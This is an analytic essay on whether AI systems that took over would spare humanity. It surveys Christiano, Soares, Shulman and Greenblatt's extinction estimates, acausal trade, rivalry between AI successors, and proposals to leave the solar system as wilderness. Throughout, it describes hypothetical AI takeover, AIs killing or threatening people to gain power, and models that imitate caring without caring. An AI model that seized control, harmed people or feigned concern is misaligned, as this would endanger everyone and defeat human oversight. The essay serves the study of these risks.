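Because sparing Earth would take such a small share of the successors' resources, Christiano expected even a faint preference to decide whether people survive. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, saving strangers they hardly care about, getting authors to treat fictional characters well, and showing respect to gods they don't believe in. Christiano thought the real question was whether an AI would care at all, and he complained that Soares had not discussed it.

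Soares answered that he had been writing for the many people who doubted even that an indifferent AI would kill them. He believes that getting an AI to care about people a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it entirely good goals.

The researcher Carl Shulman agreed with nearly all of Christiano's comment but objected that an indifferent AI could still have practical reasons to spare people. It might learn something from them, trade with them, or worry about how other powerful beings would react if it killed them. When sparing people takes so few resources, even weak reasons like these might be enough.

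Shulman also answered Soares's argument that an AI would remove people to stop them from building a rival. He said that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with the people's own bodies. If the guards ran on hardware as efficient as the brain, five of them would use 100 W, the same as the person they guarded. Eight billion people and their guards would together use 1.6 × 10¹² W, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output.

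That is a trivial amount of energy for the owner of a Dyson swarm but not for an AI that has just taken over, because it is about 8% of what humanity uses today. Christiano listed three causes of human extinction that he thought more likely than indifference. AI systems might fight each other and take what people need to live, a weak AI might find killing people the easiest way to take power, or an AI might want something that conflicts with human survival, such as turning Earth itself into a data centre. The largest disagreement between Christiano and Soares is therefore about AI minds, and Ord's rate cannot resolve it.

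### A share of the universe or a fixed price

"Caring slightly" can mean at least two things that lead to opposite decisions. The difference emerged in comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

Suppose a successor can reach N galaxies, and sparing Earth costs it a fraction c of them. If it values every galaxy equally and a living Earth at a fixed v galaxies, its utility is

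U = G + v

where G is the number of galaxies it ends up with, and it counts v only if Earth survives. It spares Earth only if v is greater than cN. For a month's delay, the Earth has to be worth more than a quarter of a galaxy, or about 25 billion stars. For a year, it has to be worth more than three galaxies.

Now suppose each additional galaxy matters less than the one before, for example because

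U = ln G + w

where w is the value of a living Earth. Losing a fraction c of its galaxies lowers ln G by about c, so the successor spares Earth if w is greater than c, however many galaxies there are. A w of one billionth would be enough to justify a delay of almost five years.

One commenter argued that caring slightly about something most naturally means placing a small, fixed value on each unit of it. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and both sell for the same price, you spend your whole budget on peaches rather than 1% of it on apples. An AI that slightly preferred a universe with people in it would use each galaxy for whatever it liked best. The commenter concluded that slight caring isn't enough by default to spare people, unless the AI also values each additional unit of the same thing less or has some other reason to spread its resources around.

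Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means being willing to spend a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. He said this doesn't require valuing variety or getting less value from each extra galaxy. He agreed that an AI interested only in the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the humans who happened to be using some of it. But he said people aren't like that, and that even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

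Another commenter called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share human insensitivity to scale, because the same flaw would ruin many of its other abilities. That seems right about some human habits. Someone who would pay the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 is usually making a mistake, and training could correct it. But refusing to kill people for gain doesn't depend on such a mistake, since a mind could correctly calculate how many galaxies it was giving up and still refuse.

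A third commenter estimated how much computing could be done with the matter needed to keep one person alive, taken as 100 times their body weight. It could perform 10³⁹ operations in a second, as many as all of today's computers would perform in about three billion years. The commenter took this to rule out keeping people in bodies. But at that allowance, all eight billion people would need only about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass. The estimate therefore doesn't settle the dispute, because the computing given up is enormous in absolute terms but a tiny share of what is available.

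Even with a share, slight caring could fail. An AI that cared about a trillion other things as much as it cared about people could give people no more than a trillionth of its resources, which would not be enough for a month's delay. Greenblatt also notes that people and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities unlike anything else they do. An AI might likewise intend to save humanity but never act on it.

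Impatience would be a bigger problem. If an AI valued next year 1% less than this year, delaying all its plans by a month would reduce their value to it by roughly one part in 1,200, about 50 million times the reduction a patient AI would face from losing galaxies. It would need to care about people much more than slightly to accept that delay. Greenblatt expects impatience to make takeover less likely, though, because an impatient AI has less to gain from the distant future and would be more willing to accept a deal with humans.

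### Caring about the wrong thing

An AI could care about something very like humans without caring about humans. Soares considers this moderately likely, but doesn't count it as survival if the AI replaces people with an improved imitation. He compares it to people preserving nature, who might well change it deeply, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes gave the example of someone who wants a pet and is satisfied with a plush toy.

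Training could also leave an AI with odd preferences about people, because people feature so heavily in its training data. The commenter with the peaches listed some, such as making everyone as law-abiding as possible, or producing plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. Anyone who relies on small preferences to save humanity has to consider these too. Greenblatt does, but gives them less weight because he thinks an AI that had reflected on its goals would probably care about something less specific than the condition of the people now alive.

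People would be much safer with an AI that respected what existing creatures want. Greenblatt thinks AI systems could fairly easily end up with a little of this respect, even if their builders made little effort to instil it, because humans have some of it. His critics reply that he is generalising from a single example, and that an AI with this trait would already be close to having good goals. A commenter on Soares's essay argued that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of others. Such an AI would not want to create humans, but it would avoid harming any it found, and would treat a race of octopus people the same way.

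Another reader asked Soares why today's language models, which seem to care more than a little about people, are not evidence against his view. He answered that a model can predict how a caring person sounds without caring. He expected advanced AI systems to understand human values perfectly well, and thought the hard part was getting them to act on the right version. A slightly wrong version could ruin the future if a superintelligence pursued it everywhere.

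That last argument is weaker on the question of whether people survive. An AI in charge of the whole universe has to get many things right to produce a future people would like, but leaving eight billion people alone is much simpler, though the AI would still have to understand that this includes keeping Earth habitable, for example by not boiling the oceans.

### Payment from strangers

Someone else might pay successors to keep people alive. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens it met later. Aliens might want the recordings for a zoo, for research or out of kindness.

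Other proposals involve parties who never meet. Christiano suggests that humans who had kept control of their own future could simulate AI systems that wrongly believed they had won, and reward the ones that treated people well. An AI that had just taken over could not rule out that it was in such a simulation. Suppose it assigns probability p to this and expects the reward to be worth a fraction f of everything it could gain from the real universe. If p is small, sparing people is the better choice when pf is greater than c, the fraction lost to the delay. If f is a thousandth and the delay is a month, p needs to be only about one in 50 million.

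This is an example of *acausal trade*, in which each party does something for the other because it predicts that the other would do the same, although they cannot communicate. A related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, is that an agent who chooses to cooperate gains evidence that similar agents elsewhere are cooperating too. Christiano thought it was enough by itself to make an AI care very slightly. Soares said it had seemed like "mumbo-jumbo" whenever he tried to look at it closely.

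An AI that took a chance of one in 50 million seriously would have to consider other testers too. Some might want people frozen, or might reward an AI for using the planet well. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compared this to Pascal's wager with several gods who want different things. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if whoever offered the most wanted something most people would consider as bad as death. The reward also has to come from someone who succeeded where humanity failed and would rather rescue strangers than use the resources for something else. Greenblatt thinks a few such rescuers might be enough.

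Nobody can observe these trades, and an AI would have to accept the reasoning before it had killed anyone. A commenter on Soares's essay gave such arguments some weight but still thought it "totally insane to depend on this".

### Greenblatt's estimates

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* turns these arguments into probabilities. If there is a takeover, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of human extinction at 25%. He defines extinction as everyone dying as a result of the takeover within 300 years of it. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires them until they are no longer themselves, or uploads them in a way they would reject after thinking it over. He counts people who are content to be uploaded as alive.

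He starts with industrial expansion. He thinks there is an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from caring or from payment, and about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. That gives roughly a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that such a motive exists and is enough. He also sees a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. After also allowing for the possibility that AI systems don't want to expand quickly, he arrives at about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

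| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AI systems that want to kill or remake people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction |

The three chances of extinction add up to about 23%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds another quarter of humanity on average. The expected death toll is therefore about half of humanity.

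Greenblatt's 85% and 20% are judgements made without data, and he calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. In a later comment he gave a 35% chance that AI systems would care enough on their own to use a ten-billionth of their resources to keep people alive. He gave a 75% chance that offering them something in return would persuade them to, if they took acausal trade seriously and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one applies is 84% (1 − 0.65 × 0.25), close to his original 85%.

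The estimate therefore depends heavily on acausal trade. Without it, the chance of a sufficient motive falls to 35%, and the chance that expansion kills a large share of people rises from 25% to about 70%. Anyone who agrees with Greenblatt about kindness but rejects acausal trade should be much more pessimistic than he is.

In the same comment he became somewhat more pessimistic himself, raising his estimates to perhaps 35% that expansion kills more than half of humanity and perhaps 25% that it causes something close to extinction. With his other figures unchanged, the total chance of extinction would be about a third. He thinks moderate disagreements about these numbers shouldn't change what people do, because losing control of the future would be a disaster even if nobody died.

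### What is cheapest to save

Greenblatt compares three ways a successor could save people. Keeping them only as uploads might take around a trillionth of its resources or less. Keeping them alive in shelters would take more, and preserving the living Earth would take the most, though probably still less than a billionth.

Ranking them by the energy each would need gives the same order. The figures for uploads assume hardware as efficient as the brain, and those for shelters assume 10,000 W a person, roughly what an average American uses now.

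| What successors keep | Power (W) | Share of the Sun's output | What happens to other living things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight billion uploads | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | They die |
| Eight billion people in shelters | 8 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | They die, except for any in the shelters |
| The living Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Most could survive |

Storing recordings of people without running them would take even fewer resources. At 10¹⁵ bits a person, recordings of everyone now alive would fit on about 20 million tonnes of today's hard drives, as much as the weight of steel the world makes in four or five days. But people whose recordings are never run are dead for practical purposes, and Greenblatt counts them as dead.

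Counting the delay each option causes narrows the gap between them. Greenblatt suggests that AI systems could expand at full speed until they were able to build shelters, pause while they moved people in, and then resume. He thinks this would probably delay them by less than a month. In a later comment, he judged that scanning everyone's brain would cause a comparable delay. Leaving Earth intact and growing in space instead would probably delay them by less than a year. At Ord's rate, they would lose up to a quarter of a galaxy by building shelters and up to three galaxies by leaving Earth intact.

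Humans might therefore survive the destruction of the biosphere. An AI could keep eight billion people healthy underground while its industry boiled the oceans above them. Greenblatt's 25% estimates the chance of human extinction, so it understates the danger to other species.

How likely this is depends on what an AI ends up caring about. An AI that would provide shelters but not spare the living Earth would have to value humanity at more than a quarter of a galaxy and less than three galaxies. That is a narrow range for a quantity that could plausibly be almost anything. An AI seems more likely to care about people but not at all about forests or fish. Shelters would fully satisfy it if it cared only that people stayed alive. If it also cared what they wanted, most of them would presumably ask to keep the outdoors, and an extra year would be a small sacrifice.

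An AI might instead care about whales and chimpanzees as much as about people. One commenter thought rescue would then take far more resources, because there are so many animals and they depend on each other in complicated ways. That would be true if the AI moved them into shelters, since nobody knows how to keep all the species of an ocean alive indoors. But leaving Earth intact would protect them all at once, so the delay should not be much more than a year however many species the AI cared about.

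Payment from strangers would do less to protect other species. Another commenter pointed out that recorded minds would suit the widest range of buyers, because their owner could run them later or even rebuild the solar system around them. An AI hoping to sell humanity would therefore have good reason to scan people but much less reason to protect the places they came from.

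## Would rivalry between successors rule out restraint?

A successor with no rivals could stop growing for a month to protect Earth and lose only about one part in 60 billion of what it could eventually reach. If it has a rival that keeps growing during that month, it can lose far more.

Suppose two successors of equal size both double their industry every year, and one of them stops growing for a month. It restarts at 94% (2^(−1/12)) of the other's size and stays at that ratio as long as both grow at the same rate. If both double every week, a month is about 4.3 doublings, and the one that stopped restarts at 5% of its rival's size.

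| Doubling time | Size compared with the rival after a month's pause | Size compared with the rival after a year's pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 94% | 50% |
| 1 month | 50% | 0.02% |
| 2 weeks | 22% | About 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 week | 5% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

If the two successors later divide everything in proportion to their size, the one that paused gets 48.6% instead of half if industry doubles every year, and under 5% if it doubles every week. Even the smaller loss is nearly 3% of what it would have had, more than a billion times the fraction that a lone ruler would give up. Together the two lose almost nothing, because the rival gains what the other gives up.

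The pause would not save Earth either, because the rival's factories would keep heating the planet and covering the land. After one extra doubling, they would do as much damage as both industries would have done together.

Suppose that both successors value a living Earth. If one expects the other to race, it has no reason to pause, because the other will ruin Earth anyway. If it expects the other to pause, it can gain 1.4% of everything there is to divide by racing when industry doubles yearly, or 45% when it doubles weekly, but it would lose the living Earth. If each valued Earth at a tenth of everything, they could therefore keep to a joint pause under yearly doubling, as long as each trusted the other. Under weekly doubling, both would race.

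### When successors fight

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano named conflict between powerful AI systems as the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. In a war, growing a couple of days faster can give one AI system a much larger share of resources, even though it does not increase the total for all AI systems in the long run. He added that weak AI systems might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats.

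Soares replied that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the rivalry would soon end, and the winner could spare Earth while giving up very little. But Earth would still have to survive the contest, and the winner would have to want to spare it.

They disagree partly about how leads grow. The American research organisation RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that becomes permanent because better AI, wider use of it and reinvestment keep widening the gap. Forethought has suggested that an economy twice the size of its rival's could have a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. If economies doubled every year, a successor that paused for a year would end up half the size of an otherwise equal rival, and might then lose everything rather than a third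 of its share.

Rivalry probably threatens people less than it threatens the rest of life, because sheltering people would take little power, while keeping the outdoors alive would mean limiting growth. Eight doublings from now, human industry would use about 5 × 10¹⁵ W. If two rivals each controlled half of it, either could shelter eight billion people, at 10,000 W each, with about 3% of its power, and that share would halve with every further doubling. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists an industrial race as one case in which a small wish to keep people alive might not be enough. But that applies only if saving them would take a substantial fraction of a competitor's resources, and 3% is a small handicap outside a war.

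The race could still happen even if most successors were content with little. Yudkowsky's argument needs only one superintelligence that wants all the sunlight. Greenblatt likewise expects fast expansion even if only some AI systems want it, unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them. If ten successors each had a one in five chance of being ambitious, and the chances were independent, there would be an 89% chance that at least one was. But the chances might not be independent, because companies train their systems in similar ways, so all ten might turn out modest or all ambitious.

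The same pressure could apply while people were still in charge. In a 2026 interview, Forethought and Binder discussed why competition makes slow growth unstable. In his article, Binder argues that even if the United States and China agreed to forgo automated industry, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots. Abstaining would also be dangerous, because an automated economy could build weapons without workers and use them with few soldiers.

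Even spending on comfort would slow a country's growth. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. In five years it would grow eightfold, while one that reinvested everything would grow about fiftyfold at his central rate. He concludes that someone would always say yes to the robots, a political prediction that his production data cannot test.

### Burning the commons

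Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out where a race like this might lead if it spread to other stars. He imagined colonists who send out "seeds", which are craft that land near a star, build an economy there and launch seeds of their own. Nobody can enforce a claim to an unsettled star, so whoever lands first gets it. The colonists differ in what they value, and they have been spreading for so long that only the fastest are still at the frontier.

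If a colony can launch N seeds, and A seeds have to set out for one to survive the journey, each colony founds N/A new ones. If N/A were greater than 1 at the front of the expansion, a colony could launch sooner or aim farther, accept fewer survivors and still pull ahead of the others. Its descendants would become the new front. This goes on until N/A falls to 1. By then, the colonists of an average star have turned its most useful resources into seeds, and all but one of those seeds are lost on the way.

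Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. He thought that collecting most of a star's light, or mining the star itself, might take too long to be worth the effort for colonists in a hurry. This could explain why a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found that surrounding matter blocked less than 1% of each star's light.

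If so, racing successors would probably leave most of the Sun's mass alone, contrary to what Taylor expects. Earth would be in more danger, because its surface has sunlight, ore and working factories that they could use to grow quickly. A thin swarm of solar collectors built on Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule would also soon yield more energy than it took to build. Hanson found that, in the cases he could solve, colonists should not leave a star until growth there had slowed, so they would first use up the resources at home that they could exploit quickly.

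Hanson did not claim that this future was likely. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants. His model also leaves out slower colonists, who might come later for whatever the fast ones left.

To rule out such a race, he imagined a strong central government that kept nearly all colonists alike for a million years. While the home system was still growing, the government could send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who broke away. Once growth at home slowed and enough different kinds of colonist were far enough away, it could no longer catch those who broke away.

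Control would be easier inside the solar system, where light takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune, than between stars, where it takes over four years to reach the nearest one. The danger to Earth comes during this early period, before successors spread to other stars. Successors who wanted art or luxury could race first and enjoy them later, but they could not later enjoy a forest that the race had destroyed.

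### What restraint needs in order to hold

Rivals that agreed to stop growing would need to catch a cheat before its lead mattered. A successor that secretly resumed growth would be 10% ahead after about seven weeks if its industry doubled every year, or after one day if it doubled every week. Large industry is hard to hide because it gives off heat, which Dyson proposed using to find alien civilisations, but a small site is much easier to conceal. A hidden factory a millionth the size of its owner's existing industry would match that industry after 20 doublings, so inspectors would have to find small sites in remote places.

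Property rights could remove most of the reason to hurry. If two rivals were each certain to get half of the Sun's light, however fast they grew, each would lose no more from a month's pause than a lone ruler would. But this works only if the stronger rival later honours the deal. After a month of weekly doubling, a successor that had raced would be 20 times as large as one that had paused, and could keep everything unless somebody stopped it.

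Hanson expects a colony that has settled a star to be able to defend it with far fewer resources than an invader would need to attack it. That would help successors keep what they had already occupied, but not collect what someone had promised them. Forethought argues that agreements to share power in a world with advanced AI are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress speeds up sharply.

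Modest successors might instead use force against an ambitious one. If it had a thousandth of their combined industry and they had stopped growing, it would need ten doublings to match them. They would have ten years to act if its industry doubled every year, or ten weeks if it doubled every week. They would have to notice it early, agree on how to share the burden, and convince it that they would attack. If the threat failed, people could be caught in the kind of war that Christiano worries about.

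A power far ahead of the rest could show restraint without their agreement. Binder points out that a two-year head start under yearly doubling means four times the output, so the leader could stop for two years before its rival caught up. Under weekly doubling, it would need 20 times its rival's output to stop for a month. Earth would then depend on what that power wanted and how long it lasted. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, credit Soviet central control with preserving an ancient woodland, the Belovezhskaya pushcha, through the twentieth century's wars and industry. Much of the forest is now at risk because the protection did not outlast the Soviet Union.

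### One-eighth of the solar system

Elvis and Milligan favor agreeing on limits before anyone has much to lose from them. They propose that, while economic growth remains exponential, people should use no more than one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials and leave the rest as wilderness. They chose an eighth because it leaves three doublings, to a quarter, a half and then the whole, before the materials run out.

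The calculation assumes growth of 3.5% a year, about the rate at which iron use has grown since the start of the Industrial Revolution. At that rate, use doubles every 20 years. A space economy would reach the limit in about 400 years and would then have 60 years to stop growing. Reaching farther out would add little time. The Kuiper Belt, a ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, enough for about three more doublings. The Oort cloud of comets, at least 100 times farther away, would add about four more doublings.

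The limit is more generous than it sounds, since an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is still more than a million times Earth's known reserves. But it gives 60 years' warning only if use grows at a human pace. If use doubled every year, the last three doublings would take three years, and if it doubled every week, three weeks. To keep 60 years' warning with use doubling every year, miners would have to stop at 2⁻⁶⁰ of the total, which for the asteroid belt is about two tonnes.

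The proposal would not protect Earth's sunlight either, because it covers planets, moons, asteroids and comets but not the Sun. A complete swarm of Wright's lightest sheets would need only about 1.4% of the asteroid belt's mass, so its builders could darken Earth without coming near the proposal's limit. Preventing that would require a separate limit on how much sunlight anyone may block.

Elvis and Milligan prefer negotiation to central command, which they doubt could control the whole solar system. They would let people use more of one place if they used less of another, measuring asteroids by mass and planets by surface area. They admit that such trades invite cheating, as carbon trading did when some producers made greenhouse gases just to trade them. Setting a fair limit also requires a survey of the solar system's resources. At the present rate of about 15 planetary missions a decade,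 visiting each of the nearly 200 round worlds once would take 130 years.

Existing law has no comparable limit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets every state use space freely but prohibits claims of sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body. States may not put nuclear weapons in orbit or build military bases on celestial bodies, and they must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. The treaty does not limit how much material a state may extract or how much sunlight it may block.

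States must avoid "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth", but only those caused by bringing extraterrestrial matter to Earth, so shading the planet would not count. A state that expects its project to interfere harmfully with another state's work in space must consult first, but it does not need the other state's consent.

The treaty's provisions for checking compliance are also weak. States may visit one another's stations on the Moon and other bodies after giving reasonable notice, but they have no such right to visit collectors orbiting the Sun. The treaty creates no enforcement body, and any state can withdraw on a year's notice. During that year, an economy that doubles annually would double once, while one that doubles weekly would double 52 times.

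Space agencies do follow some strict rules. NASA, for example, allows no more than 500,000 bacterial spores on the hardware that a mission lands on Mars, to avoid contaminating places that may have life. Agencies probably accept spore limits partly because a rival that ignored them would gain little power, whereas a rival that ignored a limit on growth could gain a great deal. Likavčan (2025), in *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?*, thinks that protecting space as an untouched wilderness may soon become unworkable. He treats conservation as one form of construction and prefers practical rules to absolute bans.

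### Would voters dismantle the Sun?

People who stayed in charge, in their own bodies or as uploads, might be able to settle these questions together. Taylor thought successors would take the Sun apart whether or not they were united. Rival groups would do it to gain an advantage. A united society might dislike decisions that are hard to reverse, but Taylor expected it to go ahead because it could later turn the machines into something else.

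The reader who thought only something like a fanatical dictatorship would do this also gave an evolutionary reason. Over 10,000 years, natural selection would favour groups that want to raise children on Earth, so those groups would be unlikely to die out.

Others replied that those people need not notice any difference, since lamps using less than a billionth of the Sun's output could imitate its light. One asked whether it was worth giving up 80 trillion stars so that the Amish, a Christian community that avoids much modern technology, could have the real Sun. The 80 trillion figure came from an estimate that a two-year delay would put 200 galaxies out of reach. By Ord's figures, the delay would put about six galaxies out of reach.

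The first reader called this a false choice. Builders could take apart Alpha Centauri, or a thousandth of the Sun, without affecting anyone on Earth. The reader doubted that taking the rest centuries later would speed up expansion into the universe much. In the reader's view, the delay that mattered would come from refusing to cover Earth with industry at once, and no majority would vote to cover it. This seems the better argument, because voters could keep both Earth and nearly all of the distant galaxies. But it depends on voters being able to stop anyone who ignored the vote.

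Another reader objected that majorities often oppose things that turn out well, such as dense housing and genetically modified crops, and that a good democracy should not let majorities block them. But a city that wrongly refuses flats can build them later, while a biosphere destroyed by mistake might be impossible to restore.

Even conservationists might eventually want to remove some of the Sun's mass, since the Sun is slowly brightening and will make Earth too hot for life. One reader suggested removing two-thirds of it, which would leave a small star that could shine for trillions of years, and using mirrors to light Earth. The star would give off only about 2% of the Sun's present light, so the mirrors would need to collect light over about 50 times the area of Earth's disc.

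The result would also depend on who could vote. Natural selection would not favour people who raise children on Earth if there were uploads, because uploads could multiply faster. If every copy had a vote, the uploads who copied themselves most would decide what happened to the Sun. A constitutional right to sunlight could protect everyone else, but only while the majority, or someone stronger, was willing to enforce it.
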